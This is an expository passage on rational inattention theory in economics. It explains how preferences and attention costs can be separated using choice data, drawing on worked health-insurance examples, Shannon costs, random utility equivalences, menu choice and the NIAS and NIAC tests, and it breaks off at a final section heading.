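# Recovering what people want and what attention costs them from their choices

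## How costly attention shapes choice, and why it hides what people want

Rational inattention is a theory of choice in economics. Because nobody can take in all the available information, the theory treats what a person learns before choosing as itself a choice, made by weighing better decisions against the time and effort of learning. Christopher Sims founded the theory in work on macroeconomics around 2000. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) surveys later uses of it in finance, hiring and voting. The theory also bears on an older problem. Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, which can go wrong when people do not fully know what they are choosing between.

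Suppose an employee must pick one of two health insurance plans every year. Which plan suits her better changes from year to year, and over many years she picks the better one 75% of the time. She may care little which plan she gets and only glance at the documents. Or she may care a great deal, but find the documents so hard to read that she is still unsure after a whole evening with them. Her choices look the same in both cases, but an employer deciding whether to pay for clearer documents would want to know which is true.

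### From state to choice

The model has a few parts, and they come in a fixed order.

The *state* is the fact that determines how much each option is worth to the chooser, who does not know it at first. Here the two possible states are that plan A is better and that plan B is better. The chooser's *prior* is her belief about the state before she gives the plans any attention. Suppose she starts out thinking the two states are equally likely. Her options are the two plans, and she knows the utility each would give her in each state, but not which state is the true one.

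She then decides what to learn by picking an *attention strategy*, which specifies how likely each signal is in each state. A signal can be anything that shifts her beliefs, such as a line in a table of deductibles or a colleague's remark. Under one strategy, she gets the signal "A looks better" with probability 75% when A is better and 25% when B is better. Otherwise, she gets the signal "B looks better".

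After the signal she holds a *posterior*, her updated belief about the state. Half the time she sees "A looks better". The probability that she sees this signal and A is better is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, so her posterior that A is better is 0.375 / 0.5, or 75%. After the other signal it is 25%. She then takes the plan that looks best given her posterior. She needs no more signals than options in this model because, as Maćkowiak and colleagues point out, it is a waste of effort to tell apart two signals that lead to the same action.

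The *gross payoff* of a strategy is the expected utility of these final choices, before any cost of attention. If the right plan is worth 110 dollars more to her than the wrong one, and the wrong one counts as zero, then 75% accuracy has a gross payoff of 82.5 and a coin toss has a gross payoff of 55. Write $\pi$ for an attention strategy, $G(\pi)$ for its gross payoff and $K(\pi)$ for its *attention cost*, the utility she gives up to carry it out. She chooses

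$$\max_{\pi}\; G(\pi) - K(\pi).$$

The decision maker chooses her strategy with the payoffs in mind, so her mistakes depend on the stakes and are not purely random. Maćkowiak and colleagues consider an employer who must hire or reject an applicant of unknown quality. The employer seldom rejects an excellent applicant or hires a terrible one, but often errs on borderline applicants, where a mistake does little harm. If applicants from some group look good or bad enough in advance, the employer decides on that prior belief alone, without reading the file. When the group looks bad enough, an observer would see the employer consistently reject its members, even though the employer had learned nothing about them as individuals.

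### Putting a number on attention

So far $K$ could be almost anything. The most common choice comes from information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication. Shannon's measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. For a belief $\gamma$ that gives each state $\omega$ the probability $\gamma(\omega)$, it is

$$H(\gamma) = -\sum_{\omega} \gamma(\omega)\,\ln \gamma(\omega).$$

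Entropy is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone who thinks all states are equally likely. The *mutual information* between state and signal is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posteriors, which is the uncertainty the signal removes on average.

For the employee, the prior of 50% has entropy ln 2, about 0.693. A posterior of 75% has entropy −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25), about 0.562, and a posterior of 25% has the same. Her strategy therefore carries 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131 units of mutual information. (With natural logarithms the units are nats. With logarithms to base 2 they are bits, and the answer is 0.19 of a bit, out of the one full bit it would take to be certain.)

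The *Shannon cost* is $K = \lambda I$, where $I$ is mutual information and $\lambda$, the *unit cost of information*, is a fixed price per unit. If $\lambda$ is 100 dollars per nat and the stakes remain 110 dollars, some of the strategies open to her compare as follows, in dollars.

| Chance of picking the better plan | Gross payoff | Attention cost | Gross payoff minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
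| 60% | 66.0 | 2.0 | 64.0 |
| 75% | 82.5 | 13.1 | 69.4 |
| 90% | 99.0 | 36.8 | 62.2 |
| 100% | 110.0 | 69.3 | 40.7 |

The first steps away from guessing are cheap and the last steps towards certainty are dear, so she stops at about 75%.

For a second employee, the right plan is worth 1,100 dollars more than the wrong one, and a nat costs 1,000 dollars. Every dollar figure in the table is ten times larger, but the best accuracy is the same. Under the Shannon cost, accuracy in this problem depends only on the stakes divided by $\lambda$, through a version of the logit formula that economists use for discrete choice. The two employees will therefore leave identical records of their choices as long as their situations don't change.

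But mistakes cost the first employee 27.5 dollars a year on average and the second 275. If clearer documents made learning free, that would be worth about 41 dollars a year to the first and 406 to the second. And if the better plan became worth another 110 dollars to both, the first employee's accuracy would rise to 90% and the second's only to 77%.

Researchers use entropy partly for convenience, as Maćkowiak and colleagues acknowledge when they compare it to the stock production function of economics textbooks. A deeper argument is that mutual information is proportional to the average number of symbols a person must take in, provided the information can be coded in the most efficient way for the question at hand. That condition is the argument's weak point. A person counting coloured balls on a screen finds it much harder to tell 49 from 51 than 10 from 90, but the Shannon cost is the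 same for both.

In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) put a hard limit on information by letting a person's actions depend on observations only through a channel of finite capacity. He wanted to explain why behaviour adjusts sluggishly to news, and he showed that the limit could have much the same effect as the adjustment costs in standard models. Most later models instead let people buy as much information as they like at the price $\lambda$. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) offers one way to connect the two versions, by treating the price as the value of a manager's attention in other tasks.

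Higher stakes can increase attention if it is costly, but can only redirect it if the total is fixed. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) tested the fixed limit against data from existing experiments. In one of them, participants judged whether 49 or 51 balls out of 100 were red, and a right answer earned them a chance at a cash prize. As that chance rose from 5% to 95%, the share of right answers rose from 67% to 75%, which a fixed limit cannot explain. The fixed limit also failed in a task about recognising shapes. In a task about judging angles, the data gave no strong evidence against it, possibly because extra effort does little to improve such judgements. Costly attention is therefore the safer general assumption, though not a universal one.

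### What the model takes for granted

Three assumptions run through nearly all the work on recovering wants and attention costs from choices.

The first is that beliefs follow Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Posteriors must therefore average back to the prior, as the employee's do (half of 75% plus half of 25% is 50%). A person with a mistaken prior still fits the model, but will also direct their attention badly. The model does not fit someone who hears one vivid story about a refused claim and changes their beliefs much more than the story warrants.

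Second, attention cost is subtracted from utility. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, call this the standard assumption, and it goes back to George Stigler's 1961 theory of shoppers who search for a low price. The assumption rules out cases where the effort of reading changes how much the plan is worth once she has it.

The third assumption is that the cost depends on the attention strategy and not on the stakes. Reading the documents to 75% accuracy costs the employee the same whether 110 dollars or 1,100 dollars are at stake. Without this assumption, an observer who saw her accuracy change with the stakes could always say that her cost had changed too, and nothing learned from one decision would apply to the next. The assumption could fail, for instance, if the thought of a large medical bill makes a person too anxious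 to concentrate.

An obvious objection is that a person who struggles to read two insurance plans can hardly work out the best possible way to read them, as the model assumes. Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that the theory is an "as-if" benchmark, and fits best where people face the same kind of decision many times and can settle into good habits. For example, a personnel manager who goes through hundreds of CVs knows where to look, while a driver behind a car that has just burst a tyre probably does not. Choosing insurance once a year falls somewhere between the two, so it is unclear how close most people get to the best strategy.

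The benchmark also assumes people can learn in any way they like, which is often unrealistic. An oil prospector has to drill to learn what lies underground and cannot just ask a well-chosen question. Caplin and Dean's version of the model covers such cases by giving unavailable learning strategies an infinite cost.

### What it means to identify a want

Economists would say that the stakes and the unit cost of information in the example of the two employees are not *identified*. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) calls a quantity *point identified* if unlimited data of the kind in question, together with the model, would leave only one possible value for it. A century of the employee's choices would pin down her 75% more precisely, but the employer still couldn't tell whether the stakes are 110 dollars or 1,100. If the Shannon cost is right, the data do point-identify the ratio of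 the stakes to $\lambda$, which is about 1.1. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, since identification always rests on a model of where the data came from.

Data often narrow a quantity to a range without fixing its value, which is called *partial identification*. In Lewbel's example, an observer who sees that people spend an average of 30% of their budgets on food can conclude that they spend between 0% and 70% on clothing. Attention costs can be bounded in the same way. Suppose the employer knows that the stakes are 110 dollars but does not assume the Shannon cost. The employee could have guessed, for a gross payoff of 55 dollars, but she chose a strategy with a gross payoff of 82.5 dollars, so its cost to her was at most 27.5 dollars.

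That bound uses a *normalisation*, a zero point or unit that the observer fixes by convention because choices cannot reveal it. The convention here is that guessing costs nothing. Adding five dollars to the cost of every strategy, including guessing, would change none of her choices. The unit is also a convention, since an observer who counts utility and attention cost in cents instead of dollars learns nothing new about her. The two employees differ only by a factor of ten, but once dollars set the unit, the answers to practical questions, such as what clearer documents are worth, differ between them, and no convention can settle those questions.

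The economists Block and Marschak recognized the problem in 1960, long before anyone spoke of rational inattention. They were working on random utility models, in which choices vary because tastes vary, while the chooser knows every payoff. Their data were the probabilities with which a person picks each option from each possible set of options. In a passage that Caplin (2016) quotes in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, they observed that a man who sometimes picks one object and sometimes another may have trouble perceiving what they are like, or may perceive them perfectly and like them almost equally. They called the two causes "perceptibility and desirability", and thought that telling them apart could matter to anyone predicting what happens when one changes and the other does not.

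Caplin (2021), *Economic Data Engineering*, uses the example of a student who gets every question on a maths test wrong to show how badly an observer can go wrong by ignoring perceptibility. The classical theory of revealed preference infers what people want directly from their choices and assumes that they know what they are choosing. It therefore implies that the student prefers wrong answers, and is perfectly consistent in doing so. Nobody draws that conclusion about a maths test, because the examiner knows the right answers and can safely assume that the student wanted them. Mistakes are nearly as clear in some insurance choices. Researchers have found people buying plans that leave them worse off than another available plan whatever happens to their health, which is a mistake for anyone who prefers more money to less.

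In most choices the observer has no such help, because which option is better depends on the tastes the observer is trying to find out. Block and Marschak suggested recording richer data than how often people choose each option. Caplin notes that their suggestion had little lasting effect at the time.

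## Choosing data that can separate attention from taste

How much an observer can learn about what a person wants depends on which of her choices the observer records. A single choice reveals the least. Caplin points out that someone who takes an orange when she could have had an apple may prefer oranges, or may not have noticed the apple. It is more useful to know how often she picks each option from the same *menu*, or set of available options, and more useful still to know this for several menus. *State-dependent choice data* reveal even more because they show how often she picks each option in each state, but the observer must know the state, at least afterwards. The most revealing data are choices between whole menus, made before she has learned anything about the options in them.

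Knowing that the employee picks the better insurance plan 75% of the time requires state-dependent data, which record both her choice and which plan was better each year. An employer who could not tell which plan was better would see only that she took plan A about half the time. She could produce that record by tossing a coin or by reading every page and choosing the better plan every year.

### How random tastes can imitate costly attention

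Even state-dependent data can fail to separate Block and Marschak's two causes, perceptibility and desirability. In a random utility model, the chooser gets utility $v_i + \varepsilon_i$ from option $i$, where $v_i$ is stable and $\varepsilon_i$ is a taste shock that she knows but the observer does not. Suppose the employee understands both plans perfectly, but her mood each year makes one or the other more appealing. If the shocks follow the distribution behind the logit formula, with a scale of 100 dollars, they outweigh an advantage of 110 dollars in one year out of four. She therefore picks the plan with the higher $v_i$ 75% of the time, the same rate as when attention was costly. But clearer documents are worth nothing to her in this case, whereas they were worth about 41 dollars a year when she was inattentive.

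The economists Matějka and McKay showed in 2015 that this match holds generally for the Shannon cost. Let $P_i$ be the *base rate* of option $i$, meaning how often she picks it averaged over all states, given what she knew beforehand. If payoffs are measured in units of $\lambda$, an inattentive chooser picks option $i$ in state $\omega$ with probability

$$P_i(\omega) = \frac{P_i\, e^{v_i(\omega)}}{\sum_j P_j\, e^{v_j(\omega)}} = \frac{e^{v_i(\omega) + \ln P_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j(\omega) + \ln P_j}}.$$

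The right-hand side is the ordinary logit formula from random utility, with $\ln P_i$ added to each option's payoff. If two options have equal payoffs, she is more likely to choose the one she tends to pick anyway.

Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, extended the match from logit to almost any random utility model with additive shocks. They start from the average shock of whichever option the chooser takes. For given choice probabilities $q$, this average is

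$$\Omega(q) = \sum_i q_i\, \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_i \mid i \text{ is best}].$$

With logit shocks, $\Omega$ is Shannon's entropy, apart from a constant. Other shocks give other functions, which Fosgerau and colleagues call generalised entropies. They then build an attention cost from $\Omega$ in the way that mutual information comes from entropy:

$$K = \Omega(P) - \mathbb{E}\big[\Omega(P(\omega))\big],$$

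where $P$ lists the base rates and $P(\omega)$ the choice probabilities in state $\omega$. A chooser with this cost picks each option, in every state, exactly as often as a fully informed chooser with the original taste shocks and slightly shifted payoffs. The shift differs between options but is the same in all states.

The two models match because $\Omega$ plays the same role in both. A chooser with random tastes gains by taking whichever option she likes most that day, and an inattentive chooser saves effort by not telling the options apart. Shocks that are correlated across options correspond to a cost under which learning about one option also informs her about others. For instance, a shopper who inspects a few vegetables learns something about how fresh the rest are.

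The theorem holds the prior and the menu fixed. The published version, *Discrete choice and rational inattention* (2020), limits the equivalence explicitly to "one given prior over states". The shift in payoffs depends on the base rates, and these change when the prior or the menu changes. State-dependent data from one menu and one prior therefore cannot tell the two models apart, but data from a second prior or a second menu sometimes can. (The theorem also covers only generalised entropy costs. Fosgerau and colleagues note that other attention costs can produce choices that no random utility model matches.)

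Suppose plan A is now better in 70% of years instead of 50%, and the employee knows it. If only her moods vary, she still picks plan B in 75% of the years when B is better, because each plan is worth what it was before. If attention is costly, she leans towards A before she opens the documents. Under the Shannon cost, she picks A in 90% of all years, and picks B in only 25% of the years when B is better. If A were better in more than about 75% of years, she would stop reading and always take A. Random utility could also explain the shift towards A if her taste for A grew when A became the usual winner. To rule that out, the observer has to assume that tastes do not depend on the prior.

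Changing the menu can give a sharper test. Fosgerau and colleagues work through an example with three equally likely states and the Shannon cost. It is shown below without an option that nobody picks.

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Payoff in state 3 | Base rate without Z | Base rate with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 3 | 3 | 71% | 0% |
| Y | 3 | 1 | 3 | 29% | 51% |
| Z | 2 | 4 | 2 | – | 49% |

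Adding Z makes the chooser pick Y more often. Y pays badly only in state 2, where Z pays best, so it becomes worthwhile for her to find out whether the state is 2 and choose between Y and Z accordingly. She no longer needs X, which used to be the safe choice. Random utility models rule this out because they satisfy *regularity*, which means that adding an option can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. If Y was not the best option before Z was added, it cannot be the best afterwards. Laboratory experiments have since produced violations of regularity.

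### Why the difference matters for welfare

Even when two models predict the same behaviour, it can matter which is right, as Patel (2025) shows in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*. In his model, people ignore any good whose price exceeds a personal threshold, then take the best of what remains. This is not rational inattention, because they do not weigh the benefits of attention against its cost. They all have the same tastes and differ only in their thresholds. The alternative is a standard random utility model in which everybody notices everything, tastes differ, and a dollar matters equally whatever a person's income. Patel proves that his model can reproduce any demand for a single good that fits this alternative.

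In his numerical example, everyone buys the good when it is free, nobody buys it at 3 dollars, and demand falls in a straight line in between. When the price rises from 1 dollar to 2, the share of buyers falls from two thirds to one third. The third who buy at neither price lose nothing, and the third who buy at both lose a dollar each. The models imply the same losses for these two groups but different losses for the third who stop buying.

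If tastes differ, these people stopped buying because the good was worth between 1 and 2 dollars to them, so each of them loses less than a dollar. If everyone has the same tastes and these people stopped because they no longer look at the good, they lose more. Some people still buy at prices up to 3 dollars, so the good must be worth at least 3 dollars to everyone, and a person who could have bought it for 1 dollar and now overlooks it loses at least 2 dollars. Averaged over the whole population, the price rise costs 50 cents per person in the random utility model and at least a dollar in Patel's.

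The attention model gives only a lower bound here, because the last buyers might also have stopped looking before the price exceeded what the good was worth to them. If the observer could assume that some people are attentive at every price, the price at which those people stopped buying would be exactly what the good was worth to them. Patel concedes that judging one person's loss from other people's choices is philosophically unappealing. This method also depends on everyone having the same tastes, which is hard to believe for most goods. But the opposite assumption, that everyone notices everything, is no easier to believe, and demand data alone cannot show how far each assumption is true.

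### What changing the menu reveals about overlooked options

Other models of overlooked options use changes in the menu instead of changes in price. They also don't assume that people direct their attention optimally. A person notices some of the options, for whatever reason, and chooses the one she likes best among them. What an observer can recover depends on how the model restricts what she notices.

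Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay proposed one such restriction in 2012. In *A Random Attention Model*, Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2017) summarise it as the assumption that removing an option a person had not noticed does not change which options she notices. This fits someone who reads only the first page of search results, since removing an item from the second page would not affect her. Suppose she picks a hotel from a list but switches to another when a rival is removed. She must have noticed the rival, or removing it would have changed nothing. So she saw both the rival and her original choice, and preferred her original choice. Without such a switch, the observer may learn nothing about how she ranks two options.

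Manzini and Mariotti's more specific 2014 model assumes that the chooser notices each option with its own fixed probability, independently of the others. She takes the option she likes best among those she notices, or a default, such as buying nothing, if she notices none. For example, she might prefer tea to coffee, and notice tea 80% of the time and coffee 50%. When only one drink is offered, she takes it whenever she notices it, so an observer can learn both probabilities from how often she takes each drink. When both are offered, she still takes tea 80% of the time, but she takes coffee only when she notices it and misses the tea, which happens 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, of the time. Adding tea makes her take coffee less often, but adding coffee doesn't change how often she takes tea, so she must prefer tea. The observer can recover her whole ranking and the probability that she notices each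 option.

Cattaneo and colleagues assume much less, only that removing an option never makes a person less likely to consider any particular set of the remaining options. Under this assumption, if she picks option A more often when option B is also available, she must prefer A to B. If she preferred B, she would pick A only when she had not considered B, so removing B could not make her pick A less often. They also prove that the choice frequencies reveal nothing else about her ranking, except what follows by transitivity. Under this assumption alone, the tea drinker's choices reveal nothing about her tastes, because adding one drink never makes her choose the other more often.

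Violations of regularity, by contrast, can be very informative. In another of their examples, a person offered options *a*, *b* and *c* picks *a* and *b* half the time each. Offered only two, she always picks *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*. These pairwise choices form a cycle, so they reveal no ranking if she notices everything. But she never picks *a* from the menu of *a* and *c*, and picks it half the time when *b* is added, so she prefers *a* to *b*. Adding *c* to the menu of *a* and *b* has the same effect on *b*, so she prefers *b* to *c*. She therefore prefers *a* to *c*, and must be overlooking *a* when only those two are offered.

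However, the rule can mislead if people are rationally inattentive. In the table above, Z pays more on average than Y (2.67 against 2.33), but adding Z raises the base rate of Y from 29% to 51% because it gives the chooser a reason to learn the state. An observer using the rule would wrongly conclude that she prefers Y to Z. Menu variation therefore cannot settle what people want unless the observer also knows something about why they overlook things. These models also cannot measure the cost of attention, since they do not include one.

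### What an experimenter can fix

An observer who records the state as well as the choice can see which choices are mistakes. In the original example, plan A is the better plan in 75% of the years when the employee chooses it. This figure is her *revealed posterior*, and the observer can calculate it without assuming anything about her attention cost. With data from several decision problems, the observer can also test whether any attention cost could explain her behaviour, using the no improving action switches (NIAS) and no improving attention cycles (NIAC) conditions.

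Psychologists have long gathered such data. According to Caplin, Ernst Weber was doing so in 1834, when he put the heavier of two weights in a person's left or right hand at random and asked how the weights felt. In such a study, the experimenter draws the state and so knows it. The experimenter can also set the prior, for instance by telling participants that 49 and 51 red balls are equally likely. Outside the laboratory, the observer usually has to take the long-run frequency of each state as the prior. Caplin mentions a study of grocery purchases in which the states were prices and the prior was how often each price had occurred. This works if successive prices are independent and shoppers have a fair idea of how prices usually vary.

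Rewards are harder to control, because an experimenter who pays in dollars does not know what the dollars are worth to a participant. Suppose a participant values money by its square root, so that $100 is worth only twice as much to her as $25. An experimenter who raises the reward for a right answer from $25 to $100, and thinks the stakes have quadrupled, will expect a large gain in accuracy. When the gain turns out small, the experimenter may wrongly conclude that improving her accuracy takes a lot of effort.

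The remedy is to pay participants in *probability points*, which are chances of winning one fixed prize. If we normalise the utility of the prize to 1 and of no prize to 0, a 25% chance of winning has an expected utility of 0.25 and a 100% chance has an expected utility of 1. Raising the chance from 25% to 100% therefore quadruples the stakes, however the participant feels about money. The ball-counting experiment described earlier paid participants this way.

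Probability points work only if participants treat chances as expected utility theory says they should. If someone treats a 5% chance as if it were 10%, the experimenter again doesn't know how much each point is worth to them. Careful counting may also have the same measured attention cost for two participants, three percentage points of winning, even though the prize matters far more to one of them. And an experiment that fixes the rewards in advance measures only attention, because the experimenter already knows what the participants are trying to get.

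### Choosing between menus before learning

Choices between menus can in principle reveal both what people want and what attention costs them. In *Rationally inattentive preferences and hidden information costs*, de Oliveira, Denti and colleagues (2017) consider a person who chooses a menu today, knowing that tomorrow she can study the options before she picks one. How much she values the menu depends on how hard she expects the studying to be.

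The method starts with menus that contain a single option. A person who chooses one of these menus has nothing to decide tomorrow, so she has no reason to learn anything, and attention doesn't affect how she ranks them. Her choices between them reveal her utilities and her prior in the same way as ordinary choices between gambles.

The observer then finds the sure amount that she considers just as good as each larger menu. Write $V(F)$ for the utility of that amount for menu $F$, and $G_F(\pi)$ for the gross payoff of attention strategy $\pi$ when she uses it on that menu. Because she chooses her strategy optimally, the menu must be worth at least what $\pi$ would give her after its cost, so $V(F) \geq G_F(\pi) - K(\pi)$. Rearranging gives $K(\pi) \geq G_F(\pi) - V(F)$. Every menu thus provides a lower bound on the cost of $\pi$, and de Oliveira and colleagues prove that the highest of these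 bounds is the cost itself:

$$K(\pi) = \sup_F \big[\,G_F(\pi) - V(F)\,\big].$$

For the first employee, with stakes of 110 dollars and a unit cost of 100 dollars per nat, the menu of two plans is worth 69.4 dollars. A strategy that is right 90% of the time has a gross payoff of 99 dollars on this menu, so it must cost her at least the difference, 29.6 dollars. If the stakes are about 220 dollars, 90% accuracy is her best choice and the bound rises to the true cost of 36.8 dollars.

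The same data separate the two employees whose yearly choices looked identical. If the employer offered to assign plan A without any paperwork, the first employee would expect 55 dollars from it and 69.4 dollars from choosing for herself, so she would pay up to 14.4 dollars a year to keep the choice. The second employee, whose stakes and unit cost are ten times larger, would pay up to 144 dollars.

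The recovered cost is unique only under three conventions: learning nothing is free, a more informative strategy never costs less, and mixing two strategies at random costs no more than the average of the two. De Oliveira and colleagues show that no choice between menus could contradict these conventions. But their model does make testable predictions. Adding an option to a menu should never make it worse. And a person who finds two menus equally good should not prefer a coin toss between them if she learns the result only after studying, because she would have to prepare for both.

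The formula allows for almost any attention cost, which makes it demanding to use. de Oliveira and Mensch (2026), in *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences*, identify what narrows the possibilities to *posterior-separable* costs. These have the form

$$K(\pi) = \sum_{\gamma} \pi(\gamma)\,\psi(\gamma) - \psi(\mu),$$

where $\pi(\gamma)$ is the probability that the strategy leads to posterior $\gamma$, $\mu$ is the prior and $\psi$ is a convex function. The Shannon cost is the case where $\psi$ is minus $\lambda$ times entropy.

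If a person's menu choices fit the general model and meet two further conditions, her attention cost is posterior-separable, with a $\psi$ that is smooth in a mild technical sense. The first condition, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, applies when two menus and their overlap are all equally good to her. The options outside the overlap then add nothing to either menu, and they should still add nothing when the menus are combined. The second, *ignorance equivalence*, requires that for every menu there is a single option that is as good as the whole menu and adds nothing when it joins the menu. Once the utilities and the normalisations are fixed, $\psi$ is unique.

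One of their examples shows why smoothness matters. Two states are equally likely, and the person has a safe option worth zero. Learning the state for certain costs her 0.75, and $\psi$ has a kink at the prior, so even learning a little has a noticeable cost, whereas under the Shannon cost the first small step costs almost nothing. Suppose she can also take a bet that pays about 1.19 in one state and loses about 1.31 in the other. With only this bet and the safe option, certainty would earn her 1.19 half the time, or about 0.59 on average, which is less than the 0.75 cost, and learning less does no better. The same is true if she has only the mirror-image bet on the other state. With both bets available, certainty earns her 1.19 in either state, which is well above the cost. Adding the second bet therefore makes the first worth taking, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

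Both conditions concern exact indifference between menus, which is hard to establish because people do not give the same answer every time. Data on menu choice are also scarce. Caplin found in 2016 that researchers had gathered little in the laboratory or in the field. Outside the laboratory, people seldom put a price on a set of options before they study it, let alone on the many sets the formula requires. They do sometimes choose between menus, and De Oliveira and colleagues give the example of saving, which amounts to choosing a menu of things to buy later. But people save for many reasons, and someone may also refuse a larger menu to avoid temptation, which an observer could mistake for a high cost of attention. The method also assumes that people can foresee how hard it will be for them to learn.

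Despite these difficulties, menu choice has one practical advantage over state-dependent data, since the observer never needs to find out which state occurred. The table compares the kinds of data in order of how much they can reveal.

| Data | What the observer must know or assume beforehand | What the observer can recover |
|---|---|---|
| A single choice | The chooser noticed and understood every option | She likes the chosen option at least as much as the others |
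| Frequencies from one menu | Whether tastes or perceptions vary, and in what form | Relative utilities, if the assumption is right |
| Frequencies from several menus | How the options on offer affect which ones she notices | Some or all of her ranking, and in Manzini and Mariotti's model how often she notices each option |
| State-dependent choices from one menu and one prior | The state each time | Her accuracy in each state and her revealed posteriors, but not whether her tastes are random |
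| State-dependent choices from several decision problems | The state each time, the utilities, and that tastes and attention costs stay the same | Whether any attention cost fits, and bounds on that cost |
| Choices between menus before learning | What each option pays in each state, and that she foresees her own attention costs | Utilities, prior and attention cost, up to normalisation |

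## Testing whether any attention cost fits, and bounding that cost

Caplin and Dean showed how to test whether any attention cost can explain a person's state-dependent choices, without assuming the Shannon cost or any other formula for $K$. The observer has to know the person's prior and the utility each option gives her in each state, as an experimenter who pays in probability points does. (Both conditions below also have versions for unknown utilities, but these are harder to apply.) Her prior and attention cost must stay the same across problems while the payoffs change.

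### Reading an attention strategy off choices

The observer never sees the person's signals, but can work out what she believed, on average, when she picked each option. Let $\mu(\omega)$ be the prior probability of state $\omega$, $P_i(\omega)$ the probability that she picks option $i$ in that state, and $P_i$ the option's base rate. Her revealed posterior when she picks option $i$ is

$$\gamma^i(\omega) = \frac{\mu(\omega)\,P_i(\omega)}{P_i}.$$

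When plan A is better in 70% of years, the employee picks plan B in 10% of all years and in 25% of the years when B is better. She therefore picks B correctly in 0.3 × 0.25 = 7.5% of all years, so B is the better plan in 7.5/10 = 75% of the years she picks it. The same calculation for plan A also gives 75%. However, she is right in 96% of the years when A is better and in only 25% of the years when B is better.

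The observer can then construct a *revealed attention strategy*, $\bar\pi$, by treating each option as though she picked it after exactly one signal. In each state, the probability of that signal is the probability that she picks the option, and her belief after the signal is the revealed posterior.

Her true strategy may be more informative than the revealed one. Suppose the two plans are again equally likely to be better, and the documents leave her 90% sure half the time and 60% sure the other half. She picks the plan she favours in both cases, so the observer sees a single revealed posterior of 75%. The revealed strategy cannot be more informative than the true one, because her choices can depend on the state only through what she has learned. Caplin and Dean prove that the revealed strategy is always a *garbling* of the true one, meaning that someone with her signals could reproduce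 the revealed strategy by blurring them at random.

The statistician David Blackwell proved that an attention strategy is worth at least as much as any garbling of it, in every decision problem. In the employee's problem, with stakes of 110 dollars, her true strategy and her revealed strategy are both worth 82.5 dollars because they lead to the same choices. Suppose a third plan, worth 77 dollars in either state, became available. With her true signals, she would take it whenever she was only 60% sure, and her gross payoff would rise to 88 dollars. With the revealed strategy, she would always be 75% sure, so she would never take it and her gross payoff would stay at 82.5 dollars. In general, the two strategies are worth the same in the problem where she made the choices, and the true one is worth at least as much in any other problem. Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 1*, points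 out that the test needs nothing more than this, so it does not matter that the observer cannot recover the true strategy.

### No improving action switches

The first condition is about how she uses what she has learned. Write $v_i(\omega)$ for the utility of option $i$ in state $\omega$. The data satisfy *no improving action switches* (NIAS) if, for every option $i$ that she picks and every other option $j$ she could have picked instead,

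$$\sum_\omega \gamma^i(\omega)\,v_i(\omega) \;\geq\; \sum_\omega \gamma^i(\omega)\,v_j(\omega).$$

In words, no other option would have been better, on average, on the occasions when she picked $i$.

Dean gives an example of choices that no attention cost can explain. A screen shows either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. Option *a* pays 20 if there are 49, option *b* pays 10 if there are 51, and both pay nothing otherwise. The participant picks *b* half the time when there are 49 red balls and two thirds of the time when there are 51. When she picks *b*, the probability of 49 is therefore 3/7, so she earns 5.7 on average and would have earned 8.6 by switching to *a*. She could have switched without learning anything more, and so without any extra attention cost.

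Using revealed posteriors in place of true ones does not create false alarms, because an option that is best at each of the beliefs that led her to pick it is also best at their average.

Caplin and Martin showed in 2015 that NIAS holds exactly when a person updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and makes the best choice given her information, however she got it. The condition therefore has little to do with attention itself. A failure points to a mistaken prior, beliefs that break Bayes' rule, or an observer's mistake about her utilities.

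### No improving attention cycles

The second condition is about what she chose to learn and compares decision problems. Caplin and Dean illustrate it with two problems in which a person must say which of two equally likely states is true. Problem A pays 10 for a right answer in one state and 20 in the other. Problem B pays 10 in either state. Wrong answers pay nothing. In each problem she is equally accurate in both states, so a right answer in problem A is worth 15 on average. The gross payoffs of two levels of accuracy are as follows.

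| | Right 2/3 of the time | Right 3/4 of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 10.00 | 11.25 |
| Problem B | 6.67 | 7.50 |

Suppose the observer finds that she is right 2/3 of the time in problem A and 3/4 of the time in problem B, even though less is at stake in B. In problem A she passed up an extra 1.25 that she could have gained by being as accurate as in B, so the extra accuracy must cost her at least 1.25. In problem B she chose the extra accuracy for a gain of 0.83, so it must cost her at most 0.83, and no attention cost can satisfy both bounds.

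The same contradiction appears in the totals. Her gross payoffs add up to 10 + 7.5 = 17.5. If she had swapped the two strategies, they would have added up to 11.25 + 6.67, or about 17.92. Her total attention cost would have been the same, whatever each strategy costs, because she would still have used each one once.

*No improving attention cycles* (NIAC) rules out all such gains. Write $G_n(\pi)$ for the gross payoff of strategy $\pi$ in problem $n$, and $\bar\pi_n$ for the strategy revealed in that problem. For any sequence of problems 1 to $J$, with problem $J+1$ standing for problem 1 again, the condition is

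$$\sum_{n=1}^{J} G_n(\bar\pi_n) \;\geq\; \sum_{n=1}^{J} G_n(\bar\pi_{n+1}).$$

Under NIAC, a decision maker cannot raise her total gross payoff by using in each problem the attention strategy from the next, and in the last problem the strategy from the first. Checking pairs of problems is not always enough, because rotating strategies among three problems can raise the total even when no swap between two does. With only one problem, there are no strategies to exchange, so NIAC always holds and only NIAS can fail.

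Participants in the ball-counting experiment satisfied NIAC but failed the stricter condition that choices must meet if attention is limited but otherwise free. Caplin and colleagues calculate that the accuracy participants reached when a right answer earned 40 probability points would have gained them about 0.2 points in the problem where it earned only 5. Their lower accuracy in the 5-point problem would have lost them 1.6 points in the 40-point one. If attention were limited but free, participants had no reason to forgo the 0.2 points. If attention is costly, the extra accuracy may not have been worth the effort for so small a gain. NIAC allows this because swapping the two levels of accuracy between the problems would have lost participants more points than it gained them.

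### Why the two conditions are enough

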